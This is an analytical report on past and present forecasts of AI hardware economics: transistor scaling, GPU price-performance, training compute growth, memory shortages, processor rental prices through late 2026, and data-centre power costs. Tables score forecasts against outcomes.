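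According to Flamm, a more serious slowdown followed. The two-year cycle ended in 2014. The industry had also expected to move to 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre node, which would have lowered the processing cost per area again. Intel adopted that node in 2012 without the larger wafers, and nobody had introduced them by 2020. If a node takes three years instead of two and raises the processing cost per area by 30%, the cost of a transistor falls by only 13% a year.

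Economists disagree about whether price declines slowed as much. The official American index shows processor prices falling by 6% a year from 2009 to 2013, whereas Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) estimate 42%. A processor that cost $100 in 2009 would have an equivalent for $78 four years later at the first rate and for $11 at the second. Flamm, who built his own index, thinks findings of an unchanged rate of decline come from leaving out chip characteristics that matter. Because economists still could not agree years later on whether this break had happened, nobody can score a forecast of its date.

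### Dates for the last shrink

People have predicted the end of Moore's law for as long as engineers have relied on it. The 2015 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors forecast that transistors in processors would stop shrinking in about 2021. The 2022 edition of its successor, the IRDS, forecast that shrinking would slow and saturate around 2028, about seven years later than the date in the 2015 edition.

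Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu's *Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch AI, 2022) has the most explicit model for AI hardware. It fits the speed of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to transistor size and number of cores, which explain almost all of the progress, and extends both trends until each hits a limit. The model assumes that transistors cannot shrink below 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and that their limit is probably below 3 nanometres. For cores, it assumes that designers cannot go much below the smallest number of transistors per core seen so far.

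In each simulated future, the performance trend changes twice, first when transistors stop shrinking and then when chips stop gaining cores. The median dates are 2030 and 2033. Performance is flat after the second change, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expect it to level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, does about 0.67 × 10¹⁴, so the low end of the range was only 50% above a chip then reaching the market.

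The forecast window in *Predicting GPU Performance* is still open, but the paper forecasts speed, not cost. According to its writers' comments under the paper, they had wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate. The forecast also leaves out chips stacked in three dimensions and assumes that transistors keep shrinking at the pace of the previous fifteen years. Slower shrinking would delay the kinks in the trend, making progress weaker now and its end less abrupt, and a buyer would probably never notice a kink.

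Other estimates of the limit differ widely. Epoch AI's survey of them includes a 2021 analysis by the blogger Veedrac, who argued that engineers could still raise transistor density 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works. It also includes a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who expected computing per dollar to level off at about a million times its 2020 level. Reaching that level would take until about 2070 at Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years, or until about 2055 at the faster rate that Epoch AI now measures.

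| Who and when | Forecast | Actual date | Direction right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1975 | Doubling slows to about two years by 1980 | Mid-1970s for memory chips | Yes |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | Heat becomes unmanageable by about 2005 | 2004 | Yes |
| International roadmap, 2001 | Clock speeds rise past 11 gigahertz by 2010 | Stalled from about 2004 | No |
| Industry plans for larger wafers | Processing cost drops at the 22-nanometre node (2012) | None by 2020 | No |
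| International roadmap, 2015 | Transistors stop shrinking in about 2021 | None by then | No |
| IRDS, 2022 | Shrinking saturates around 2028 | Open | Open |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022 | GPU speed levels off in 2027–2035 | Open | Open |

### What a dollar of computing buys

Epoch AI has measured price-performance in two ways, and a careless reader could mistake the difference for an acceleration.

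| | Estimate of 2022 | Estimate of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 470 GPU models released 2006–2021 | 24 AI chips sold 2023–2025 |
| Performance | 32-bit operations per second | Operations per second times bits per number |
| Weighting | Each model counts once | Each chip counts by the money spent on it |
| Doubling time | 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24–2.72) | 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4–2.3) |
| Yearly fall in the price of a fixed amount | 25% | 33% |

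Training mostly uses 16-bit or shorter numbers, and AI chips have special circuits for them. An H100 does about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second in its ordinary circuits and nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the special ones. If operations are multiplied by the number of bits, the special circuits do more than seven times as much work. Epoch AI's 2022 estimate left out this gain because it counted only 32-bit speed, and it also included GPUs for video games. For 26 GPU models that researchers used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with an interval from 1.54 to 3.13 years that easily contains the newer figure.

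The weighting matters as much as the unit. In Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, the average can improve when buyers move to a newer chip, even if no chip becomes cheaper. Price-performance grew only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100 and the closely related H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An analyst in mid-2024 could have wrongly concluded from six quarters of data that the trend had broken. The growth estimate also depends on the method. Fitting a line through twelve quarters gives 49% a year, while using only the first and last quarters, as Farmer and Lafond would to estimate the drift, gives about 40%.

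Prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are closer to what the companies pay their manufacturers than to a market price, which makes the chips' performance per dollar look better. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed but counts only GPUs for AI, so its series matches neither of Epoch AI's. The loosest measure is "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, which originally meant a 25-fold gain in speed every five years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that Huang's law gives nearly double the real progress, because it compares 16-bit results on old chips with 4-bit results on new ones. The number of bits can't keep halving, so a trend that includes those gains has to break, even if the chips improve as steadily as before.

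### How long developers could keep multiplying compute

OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published in May 2018, found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term.

The trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months had probably already ended. Its last data point was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017 that used roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3, released in May 2020, used about twice as many, but continuing the trend would have required about 550 times as many.

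Two months after OpenAI's analysis, Ryan Carey calculated for the research group AI Impacts how long anyone could afford the trend. Training runs were growing far faster than hardware was getting cheaper, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey concluded that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years, ending between 2022 and 2028, depending on how much a company or government would spend. This was correct as an upper limit, but the trend ended at least three and a half years earlier than he forecast.

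In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology extended the same trend and found that by about 2026 the largest model would cost more than US annual GDP. They argued that growth would have to slow well before then because of cost, a limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating very many processors. Those constraints are real, but the growth rate they used had been out of date for four years, so the implausible cost for 2026 mainly showed that the old trend could not still be holding.

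### Scaling to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) starts from a slower trend, with the largest training runs growing about fourfold a year. It estimates the largest run that electricity, chip production, data and latency would each allow by 2030. It concludes that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, and that electricity (covered in its own section) and chips are the tightest constraints.

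Latency, the least familiar of the four limits, arises because a model has to finish one training step before it can start the next, and each step takes at least as long as signals need to pass through the network and back. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount this adds little. Epoch AI estimated that the resulting cap on a training run is at least 3 × 10³⁰ operations. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that runs beyond 10³⁵ operations would probably need a radically different kind of computing.

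In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow for another reason. Each tenfold increase in the size of a computing cluster adds roughly a year to its construction time, so investors have to commit money earlier and with less idea of the return. When compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.7 years. If each tenfold increase took a year longer, growth would fall to about 2.4-fold a year. The slowdown would have no obvious starting date, because every project would still open on schedule.

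The best evidence so far on whether the fourfold trend is holding comes from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026) states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2022. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have brought the largest runs to nearly 4 × 10²⁷ by December 2026, about forty times Anthropic's 10²⁶ bound.

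That comparison overstates the shortfall, since "most" leaves room for exceptions. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took the statement as bad news for international agreements that would monitor AI by its computing use. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. His working figure for Fable 5.0 was 3 × 10²⁶, which is still less than a tenth of the trend. Nesov also mentioned a larger run that Anthropic has voluntarily put off until January 2027, so part of any slowdown may be a choice. Anthropic is also only one company, and a competitor may have run something much larger.

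The statement is also relevant to Cottier and colleagues' projection of a $1 billion training run by the start of 2027. Performing 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million if an H100 costs $2 per hour, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and runs at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed.

Total spending has not slowed. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling each year. This money pays for experiments and serving customers as well as training, so it can keep growing while individual training runs do not.

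| Who and when | Forecast | Actual date | Direction right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2018 | 3.4-month doubling may well continue for now | Ended about 2018 | No |
| Carey, July 2018 | Trend ends by 2022–2028 | About 2018 | Yes, but late |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | Growth slows well before 2026 | About 2018 | Yes, but after the event |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | No break before a $1 billion run at the start of 2027 | Open | Open |
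| Epoch AI, 2024 | Runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations feasible by 2030 | Open | Open |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Growth slows soon as lead times lengthen | Open | Open |

### Right cause, wrong date

Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that money would limit training runs but wrong about the growth rate. A limit a thousand times above today's level is 2.8 years away at the rate OpenAI measured and 5 years away at fourfold annual growth. A forecaster who relies on the faster rate will also fail to notice that the trend has already changed. Carey made the calculation two months after OpenAI's analysis appeared, when the only sign of a change was that no training run had surpassed AlphaGo Zero's in nine months.

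Even today's level of training compute is uncertain. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.x models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now guesses that they took about half the hardware time this implied. Kaplan writes that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. If compute grows fourfold a year, an estimate three times too high makes any limit seem to arrive 0.8 years too early. It can also hide a slowdown, because the analyst plots the expected growth instead of the actual growth.

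The 2015 roadmap failed in a different way. It correctly predicted that shrinking transistors would get harder and more expensive, but manufacturers found ways to continue past the limit it gave. Physical arguments are much better at showing that a limit exists than at showing where it is. Atoms set a minimum size for transistors, but the practical limit is the smallest transistor that someone can make reliably and sell at a profit. That depends on what buyers will pay, and AI developers pay a great deal for chips.

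The hardest errors to avoid come from substitutes, because a forecast can be right about a limit and still wrong about the cost. Clock speeds stopped rising, but the cost of computing for AI still fell because chipmakers added cores and special circuits. Developers have also found cheaper ways to improve a model than making the training run larger. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress for most of the recent growth in capabilities. A developer with such options has less reason to keep raising its spending as fast as it can,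 and may slow down years before reaching a spending limit.

Defenders of this kind of forecast can reply that a limit is only meant to give the latest date a trend can continue to, and Carey's estimate holds up on that reading. But a buyer needs to know when prices will change, and a trend that must end within ten years could still break tomorrow. Forecasters also revise their upper limits, as the roadmaps show.

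Moore and Gelsinger did better. Each forecast less than six years ahead and focused on one component of the trend that was already close to its ceiling and still approaching it fast. Moore also measured how much room was left before that ceiling. Neither had to know the final limit to computing.

Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing, and that spending is growing fourfold annually. At that rate it would pass 1% of American economic output, roughly $310 billion, early in 2028. If investors would tolerate 3%, it would reach that limit only ten months later. But revenue pays for part of the spending, so a company whose sales grow as fast as its costs may not be limited at either level. Although the spending is easy to measure, the date it reaches a limit depends on what customers buy over the next eighteen months.

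## Memory prices and processor rents from 2023 to 2026

The price of computing can rise even as the technology improves if AI developers raise their spending faster than chipmakers can add factories. In October 2025, renting an Nvidia H100, the leading AI processor of 2023, on a one-year contract cost about $1.70 an hour. By April 2026 it cost about $2.40, even though Nvidia was selling a newer generation, Blackwell, that did far more work per dollar. Most forecasters had expected rents to fall. The price of memory chips, which make up much of the cost of an AI server, rose far more steeply over the same months.

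### Why rents can rise while chips improve

New chips limit the rent of older ones only while customers can still get the new chips. If a new chip does three times the work of an old one and rents for $4.50 an hour, nobody should pay more than $1.50 an hour for the old one. Once the new chips sell out, the old chip's rent can rise to whatever the computing is worth to the customers still looking for it.

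Rent also depends on how long the customer commits. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects the prices companies have disclosed for a megawatt of AI computing. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out processors, was getting about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months. Its competitor IREN was getting over $20 million on three-year contracts, and several firms were getting $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. At about 480 of Nvidia's GB300 processors per megawatt, that is roughly $9.50 an hour per processor for the shortest contracts and $2.30 to $4.40 for the longest. Some of the gap comes from when the companies signed. IREN agreed the cheapest of these contracts, with Microsoft, in November 2025, when rents were near their low.

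Long contracts have lower rents partly because they make it easier for owners to borrow. Suppose a processor and its share of the building cost $40,000. An owner who borrows at 8% against a five-year contract needs $1.14 an hour to recover the money, before paying for electricity and staff. An owner who pays 15% and has to recover the money in three years needs $2.00. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, most banks still know little about this market and lend only when a large, creditworthy company has signed or guaranteed the contract. Rents could therefore rise if interest rates rose or lenders lost confidence, even if the chips stayed the same.

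### The memory cycle

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. They make it to common standards, so buyers can switch easily between them. A new factory costs billions of dollars and takes two to three years to build. Once it is running, its owner loses less by selling its output at a low price than by leaving it idle. Memory therefore has the same capacity cycle as lithium or silicon, with unusually deep slumps.

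In August 2021 the investment bank Morgan Stanley warned of a slump in a note titled "Memory, Winter Is Coming". Contract prices, which large buyers negotiate every month or quarter, began to fall about two months later, in the last quarter of that year. They fell slowly until mid-2022, then collapsed, and did not rise again until late 2023. The warning came a year before the worst of the fall. During the slump the three producers lost money, cut output and postponed new factories, which left them with less capacity when AI demand surged.

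In September 2024, Morgan Stanley warned of another downturn in the memory market. It expected weak sales of phones and computers to lower the price of ordinary memory, and it expected a surplus in 2025 of the special memory that AI processors use. Ordinary memory got cheaper for about six months, but its price began to rise in the spring of 2025, and the surplus of AI memory never came. By September 2025, months after prices began to rise, the bank was writing about a memory "supercycle".

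### Stacked memory and the shortage of ordinary memory

To produce each word or word fragment, a language model has to read nearly all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. The speed of that reading often limits the whole system. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters could produce at most 48 words or fragments a second for a single user. With a good server's ordinary memory, which reads about 460 gigabytes a second, the limit would be under seven.

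The H100 gets its speed from *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM). Manufacturers stack eight or more DRAM chips, connect them with thousands of vertical wires through the silicon, and put the stack beside the processor. The wires take up space, and one faulty layer can ruin a stack. HBM therefore uses about four times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*.

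Suppose the industry has 100 wafers, each making one unit of ordinary memory, and moves 20 of them to HBM. It then makes 80 units of ordinary memory and 5 of HBM. If buyers cut their purchases by only 0.25% for each 1% rise in price, as in the earlier example of the capacity cycle, the price of ordinary memory rises to 2.4 times its old level, even though no factory has closed and demand for ordinary memory hasn't changed. One rack of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, contains 72 processors with up to 288 gigabytes of HBM each. At 288 gigabytes per processor, the rack's HBM takes about as much wafer area as the memory of 5,000 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

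Forecasters could see this driver years ahead because the wafer area that HBM needs was publicly known. But to predict when the shortage would start, they also needed to know how fast AI developers' orders would grow, and they got that wrong.

### From memory chips to servers

SK hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire 2026 output. Tom's Hardware reported that contract prices for ordinary DRAM then rose by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, and that analysts projected another 58–63% rise in the second. Together, these increases would triple the price in six months.

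The increase took longer to reach the price of AI servers. In August 2026 the companies that assemble servers for Microsoft, Google, Oracle and others told customers that systems with Nvidia's chips shipping from early 2027 would in many cases cost over 15% more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, points out that Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs but is not absorbing the increase. Production costs are therefore about a quarter of the price. If Nvidia passed on only the extra dollars, a 15% price rise would mean its production costs had risen about 60%. If it raised prices enough to keep its 75% margin, a 15% rise in costs would lead to the same price rise. It is unclear from the announcement which applies, and the assemblers buy some of the memory themselves.

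Server buyers had four or five months' notice of higher prices from the assemblers and about a year's notice from the memory market. Castle and colleagues' condition for forecasting one break from another is a delay between the two, and there was one here. A buyer who saw memory prices double in early 2026 had good reason to expect server prices to rise, but would have had to guess when, and how much of the increase Nvidia would pass on.

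If hardware makes up 47–64% of a developer's costs, as Cottier and colleagues estimated, a 15% price increase adds 7–10% to the total. The increase is also small compared with the trend in price-performance. If a dollar buys 50% more computing each year, a single 15% price rise sets the trend back by about four months without changing its slope. The slope would change only if prices rose by 15% every year, which would reduce yearly growth from 50% to 30%.

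Memory prices may affect cloud companies much more. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August by the market research firm TrendForce, forecast that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would rise by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that memory would take 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If so, memory spending would more than double in 2027, while spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%. That fall is hard to reconcile with the plans for new data centres, and it would become a rise if memory's 2027 share were only a few percentage points lower.

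### When the memory shortage will end

Analysts, traders and producers can all see which memory factories are under construction, but their forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by years. In its latest forecast, TrendForce expects prices to be stable in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and the market to keep growing through 2028, with a possible pullback in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*).

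Companies that sell memory are more pessimistic about supply. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory module maker, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and supply not to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). ADATA, another Taiwanese module maker, has warned that the DRAM shortage may last ten more years (TechSpot, 2026, *NAND shortages could finally ease in 2027*). Both firms benefit when customers who fear a shortage order early.

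| Who and when | Forecast | Actual date | Direction right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, August 2021 | Downturn is coming | Last quarter of 2021 | Yes, but with no exact date |
| Morgan Stanley, September 2024 | Ordinary memory gets cheaper; surplus of HBM in 2025 | Fell until early 2025, then rose; no surplus | Yes for about six months, then no |
| ADATA, July 2026 | Shortage may last ten more years | Open | Open |
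| Analysis by the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, July 2026 | Possible glut by 2028 | Open | Open |
| Sigmaintell, September 2026 | Shortage eases in 2027; possible pullback in 2029 | Open | Open |
| Team Group, November 2026 | No balance before late 2028 | Open | Open |
| TrendForce, November 2026 | Stable prices in 2027, fall in 2028 | Open | Open |

Several of the forecasts point to 2028, and the factories that producers ordered when prices took off in late 2025 and early 2026 would open around then, between late 2027 and early 2029. But the silicon and lithium shortages show that prices can turn far from a date estimated this way. The long-term agreements that producers and large buyers keep signing could move the date. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects the agreements to worsen the imbalance in 2027, since they leave less memory for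 everyone else. They could also end the shortage early if the large buyers have ordered more than they need. Investors were already considering a glut by July, when a rally in memory companies' shares stalled, according to Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*.

### The rent of an H100

SemiAnalysis surveys over a hundred companies each month about the rents they negotiate for processors. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the range of the middle half of prices for one-year H100 contracts. It also gives a composite index, which combines the survey with advertised prices and weights the largest cloud companies more heavily.

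| Period | One-year contract, dollars per hour | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |
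| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | – |

In 2023 buyers waited many months for an H100, partly because TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, could not do enough of the packaging that joins a processor to its HBM. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the packaging shortage would ease in about a year and a half, around March 2025. One-year rents were already falling in early 2024.

Rents kept falling for the next year and a half, and most people in the industry expected this to continue. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that once Blackwell was shipping in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away". The Hopper generation includes the H100. Cloud companies were also making forecasts, because their accounts must estimate how long a server will stay useful. At the start of 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of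 AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. In June 2025 Amazon cut its H100 prices by more than 40%.

Blackwell shipped in volume on schedule, which was expected to lower H100 rents, but they stopped falling. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from spring 2026, attributes this mainly to a surge in demand, as people began using AI agents and image and video generators heavily. Memory prices also contributed. When they soared in January 2026, server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some rental companies postponed or abandoned new clusters. Rental companies also rushed to buy hardware before prices rose further, as cell and battery makers did in earlier shortages. By March SemiAnalysis could hardly find an H100 to rent for any length of time.

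Rents fell about 21% a year from early 2023 to October 2025. Extending that trend would have predicted a one-year rent of about $1.51 in April 2026, whereas the middle of SemiAnalysis's range was $2.40. A no-change forecast of $1.70 would have been closer but still far too low.

Someone watching SemiAnalysis's own survey would have needed about four months to notice that the price had turned. In January 2026 the middle of the range was only 4% above its October low, well within ordinary noise, but in February it was 22% above. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, recalls in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that in 2025 people asked why anyone needed a price index, since the price of computing would "keep going down forever".

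SemiAnalysis concluded in spring 2026 that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall, which was right for at least the next six months. The firm sells its rental data and arranges some rentals, so it benefits from an active market. But it had also stated conditions that could end the rise, including new Blackwell clusters and slower growth in AI developers' revenue.

| Who and when | Forecast | Actual date | Direction right? |
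|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, September 2023 | Packaging shortage ends around March 2025 | Rents fell from early 2024 | Yes, but about a year late |
| Huang, March 2025 | H100s lose nearly all value once Blackwell ships in volume | Rents rose from late 2025 | No |
| Most of the industry, mid-2025 | H100 rents keep falling | Low in October 2025 | No |
| SemiAnalysis, spring 2026 | Rents more likely to rise than fall | Rose until at least October 2026 | Yes, with no end date |

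### Rental indexes that disagree

The composite index in the first of these rent tables did not rise in early 2026, while one-year contracts rose by almost 40%. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies advertise a fixed hourly price and change it only occasionally. When demand jumps, customers rent all the available processors at the old price, and the price changes later, if at all. From February 2026, SemiAnalysis's separate record of on-demand prices, for customers who rent without a contract, shows only "sold out", so nobody could rent at the advertised price.

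Such an index can also fall abruptly when one company cuts its prices. The composite dropped from $3.34 in the second quarter of 2025 to $2.79 in July, probably because of Amazon's price cut in June.

Price indexes for the same processor in the same week can differ in level and in direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026, while the median advertised price for that week was $3.53, or 29% higher. The completed-rental index had fallen 1.8% in a week but risen 4.6% in thirty days.

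Rents for the B200, a Blackwell processor, are harder to interpret because the sources disagree. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, used the firm Ornn's index to show the rent rising from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. Over nearly the same weeks, GPU Markets' *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026) recorded a fall in advertised prices from about $6.66 to $5.88. SemiAnalysis's composite for the B200 stood at about $3.68 that spring. GPU Markets attributed the fall in its series to customers moving into long contracts, which made the prices of processors still on public offer a poor guide to demand.

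An analyst's choice of index therefore decides when the rise of 2026 began, or whether it happened.

| Measure | What it records | When the rise began |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year H100 | Negotiated contracts | After October 2025 |
| Silicon Data, several processors | On-demand rents at specialist firms | January 2026 |
| Ornn, B200 | Spot rents | March 2026 |
| SemiAnalysis composite, H100 | Mostly advertised prices, with contracts | No rise by March 2026 |
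| GPU Markets, B200 | Advertised prices | Still falling in mid-April 2026 |

The three rent measures that rose began rising within about five months of each other. A forecast made in mid-2025 that rents would turn "in early 2026" would be right by two of them and a few months late by the third. Some of the spread may be real, because B200 and H100 rents may have turned at different times. A record of forecasts about when rents will turn has to name the index, processor and contract length when each forecast is made, or the forecaster can later pick whichever makes the forecast look best.

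The data company S&P Global launched daily price assessments for four Nvidia processors in December 2026 to give the market a common reference. The assessments cover on-demand rentals and cheaper ones that the owner can interrupt, each priced by the hour and by the amount of text a model produces (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). They leave out long contracts, which account for most of the spending, so they may miss the next turn as the composite missed the last one.

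### The fall of November 2026

In early December SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for the B300 and GB300, Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell processors, had fallen by 10% in November. This was the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths, according to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. The record is short because these processors only reached the market in 2025.

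SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply. For most of 2026, AI developers and large cloud companies had booked nearly all new processors on contracts of about five years, and almost nobody could rent for less than three. Three sources of shorter rentals then appeared:

- Nvidia and several partners are bringing over 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
- SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer it for short rentals.
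- New American export rules have left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to overseas customers, looking for new tenants.

Together these come to 3.9 gigawatts, enough for almost two million GB300s. Buyers could already reserve 20,000 of them for delivery from February 2027.

According to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, SpaceX cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters in November from over $15 an hour to $10–12, about what its large customers pay. Anthropic also decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, an improved version of the H100. In the spring, developers had kept old processors off the market by renewing all their rentals, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks.

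Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections between processors, and falling only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 processors without fast connections. He said SpaceX urgently wanted to rent GB300s to run Grok. Musk benefits from high rents because he has 3 gigawatts of capacity to rent out, but his offer to rent more processors is some evidence that he believes rents are rising. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) also reports that customers still could not find enough clusters of 1,024 or more processors, even at a premium.

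Both accounts can be true because they concern different delivery dates. Musk wants processors that are already running, whereas much of the new supply arrives in 2027. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the H200's rent rose 14.7% to $6.88 in the week to 28 November. That same week, SpaceX was offering the H200s that Anthropic had given up, for delivery in early 2027, at about $5. Rents for the H100 and B200 also rose that week, while the B300's fell.

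One monthly fall is too little evidence to call a turning point. In the ten months to April 2026, monthly changes in the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range for one-year H100 contracts had a standard deviation of about 7%. If the B300 is equally noisy and has no trend, a fall of 10% or more would happen by chance in about one month out of sixteen. The price before the fall is also doubtful. 华尔街见闻 reports SemiAnalysis's view that short contracts traded so rarely during most of 2026 that prices were distorted. Part of the fall may be a correction of that distortion now that trading has picked up.

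The case for a lasting fall in rents rests on supply and on how quickly customers can leave. *美国AI算力租赁有多贵？*, by 龙, summarises an October analysis in which Goldman Sachs found that short rentals bring in $40–50 billion a year per gigawatt, about twice the price of long contracts. A large cloud company would need only about $12 billion a year to justify building the same capacity itself. Goldman Sachs argued that such companies pay the premium only because they cannot build fast enough, and that it will disappear once they catch up. It also warned that either side can cancel most of these short rentals at 90 days' notice, so a fall in rents could spread to most short-term customers within a quarter.

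The bank gave no date for the catch-up, and forecasts of new data centre capacity in 2027 differ. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect about 50 gigawatts, and have identified 24 gigawatts at 40 sites already in an advanced stage of construction. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 gigawatts in total. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues add that the shortage could move from buildings to the chips themselves, in which case empty data centres would not lower processor rents.

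SemiAnalysis also forecast in late November that worldwide spending on AI processors will fall by 28% in 2028, to $758 billion, according to 快科技's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026). Rents could fall before spending does, if buyers cut their orders because processors had become easy to rent, or they could fall afterwards. If a change has to last six months to count as a turning point, one in November 2026 could not be confirmed until May 2027, three months after the first of the newly available GB300s are due to begin operating.

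## Electricity prices and power supply for data centres

In the eastern United States, buyers of guaranteed electricity capacity know the price one to three years before they pay it, whereas buyers of processors or memory learn of a price rise at most a few months ahead. It should therefore be unusually easy to tell when the trend in capacity prices will break. So far, though, waiting for power has hurt data centres more than its price has.

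### What a data centre pays for

A data centre's operator pays for energy, for capacity in some markets, and for the grid connection, which can include a new substation and new lines. The utility may take years to build these. Some developers install their own gas turbines on site, either permanently or until the connection is ready.

At about 480 processors per megawatt, a GB300 and its share of the servers and cooling draw about 2.1 kilowatts. The table below shows what that electricity costs for an hour at full power. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, reports an estimate of about $3,000 per kilowatt for a new gas plant. The third row uses that estimate, with the cost spread over 20 years at 10% interest and gas bought at $4 per million British thermal units.

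| Item | Cents per GB300 per hour |
|---|---|
| Grid energy at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour | 17 |
| Guaranteed capacity at the 2024 price; at the latest price | 0.3; 2.8 |
| Own gas plant, before maintenance and spare units | 14 |
| Rent of the processor | 230–950 |

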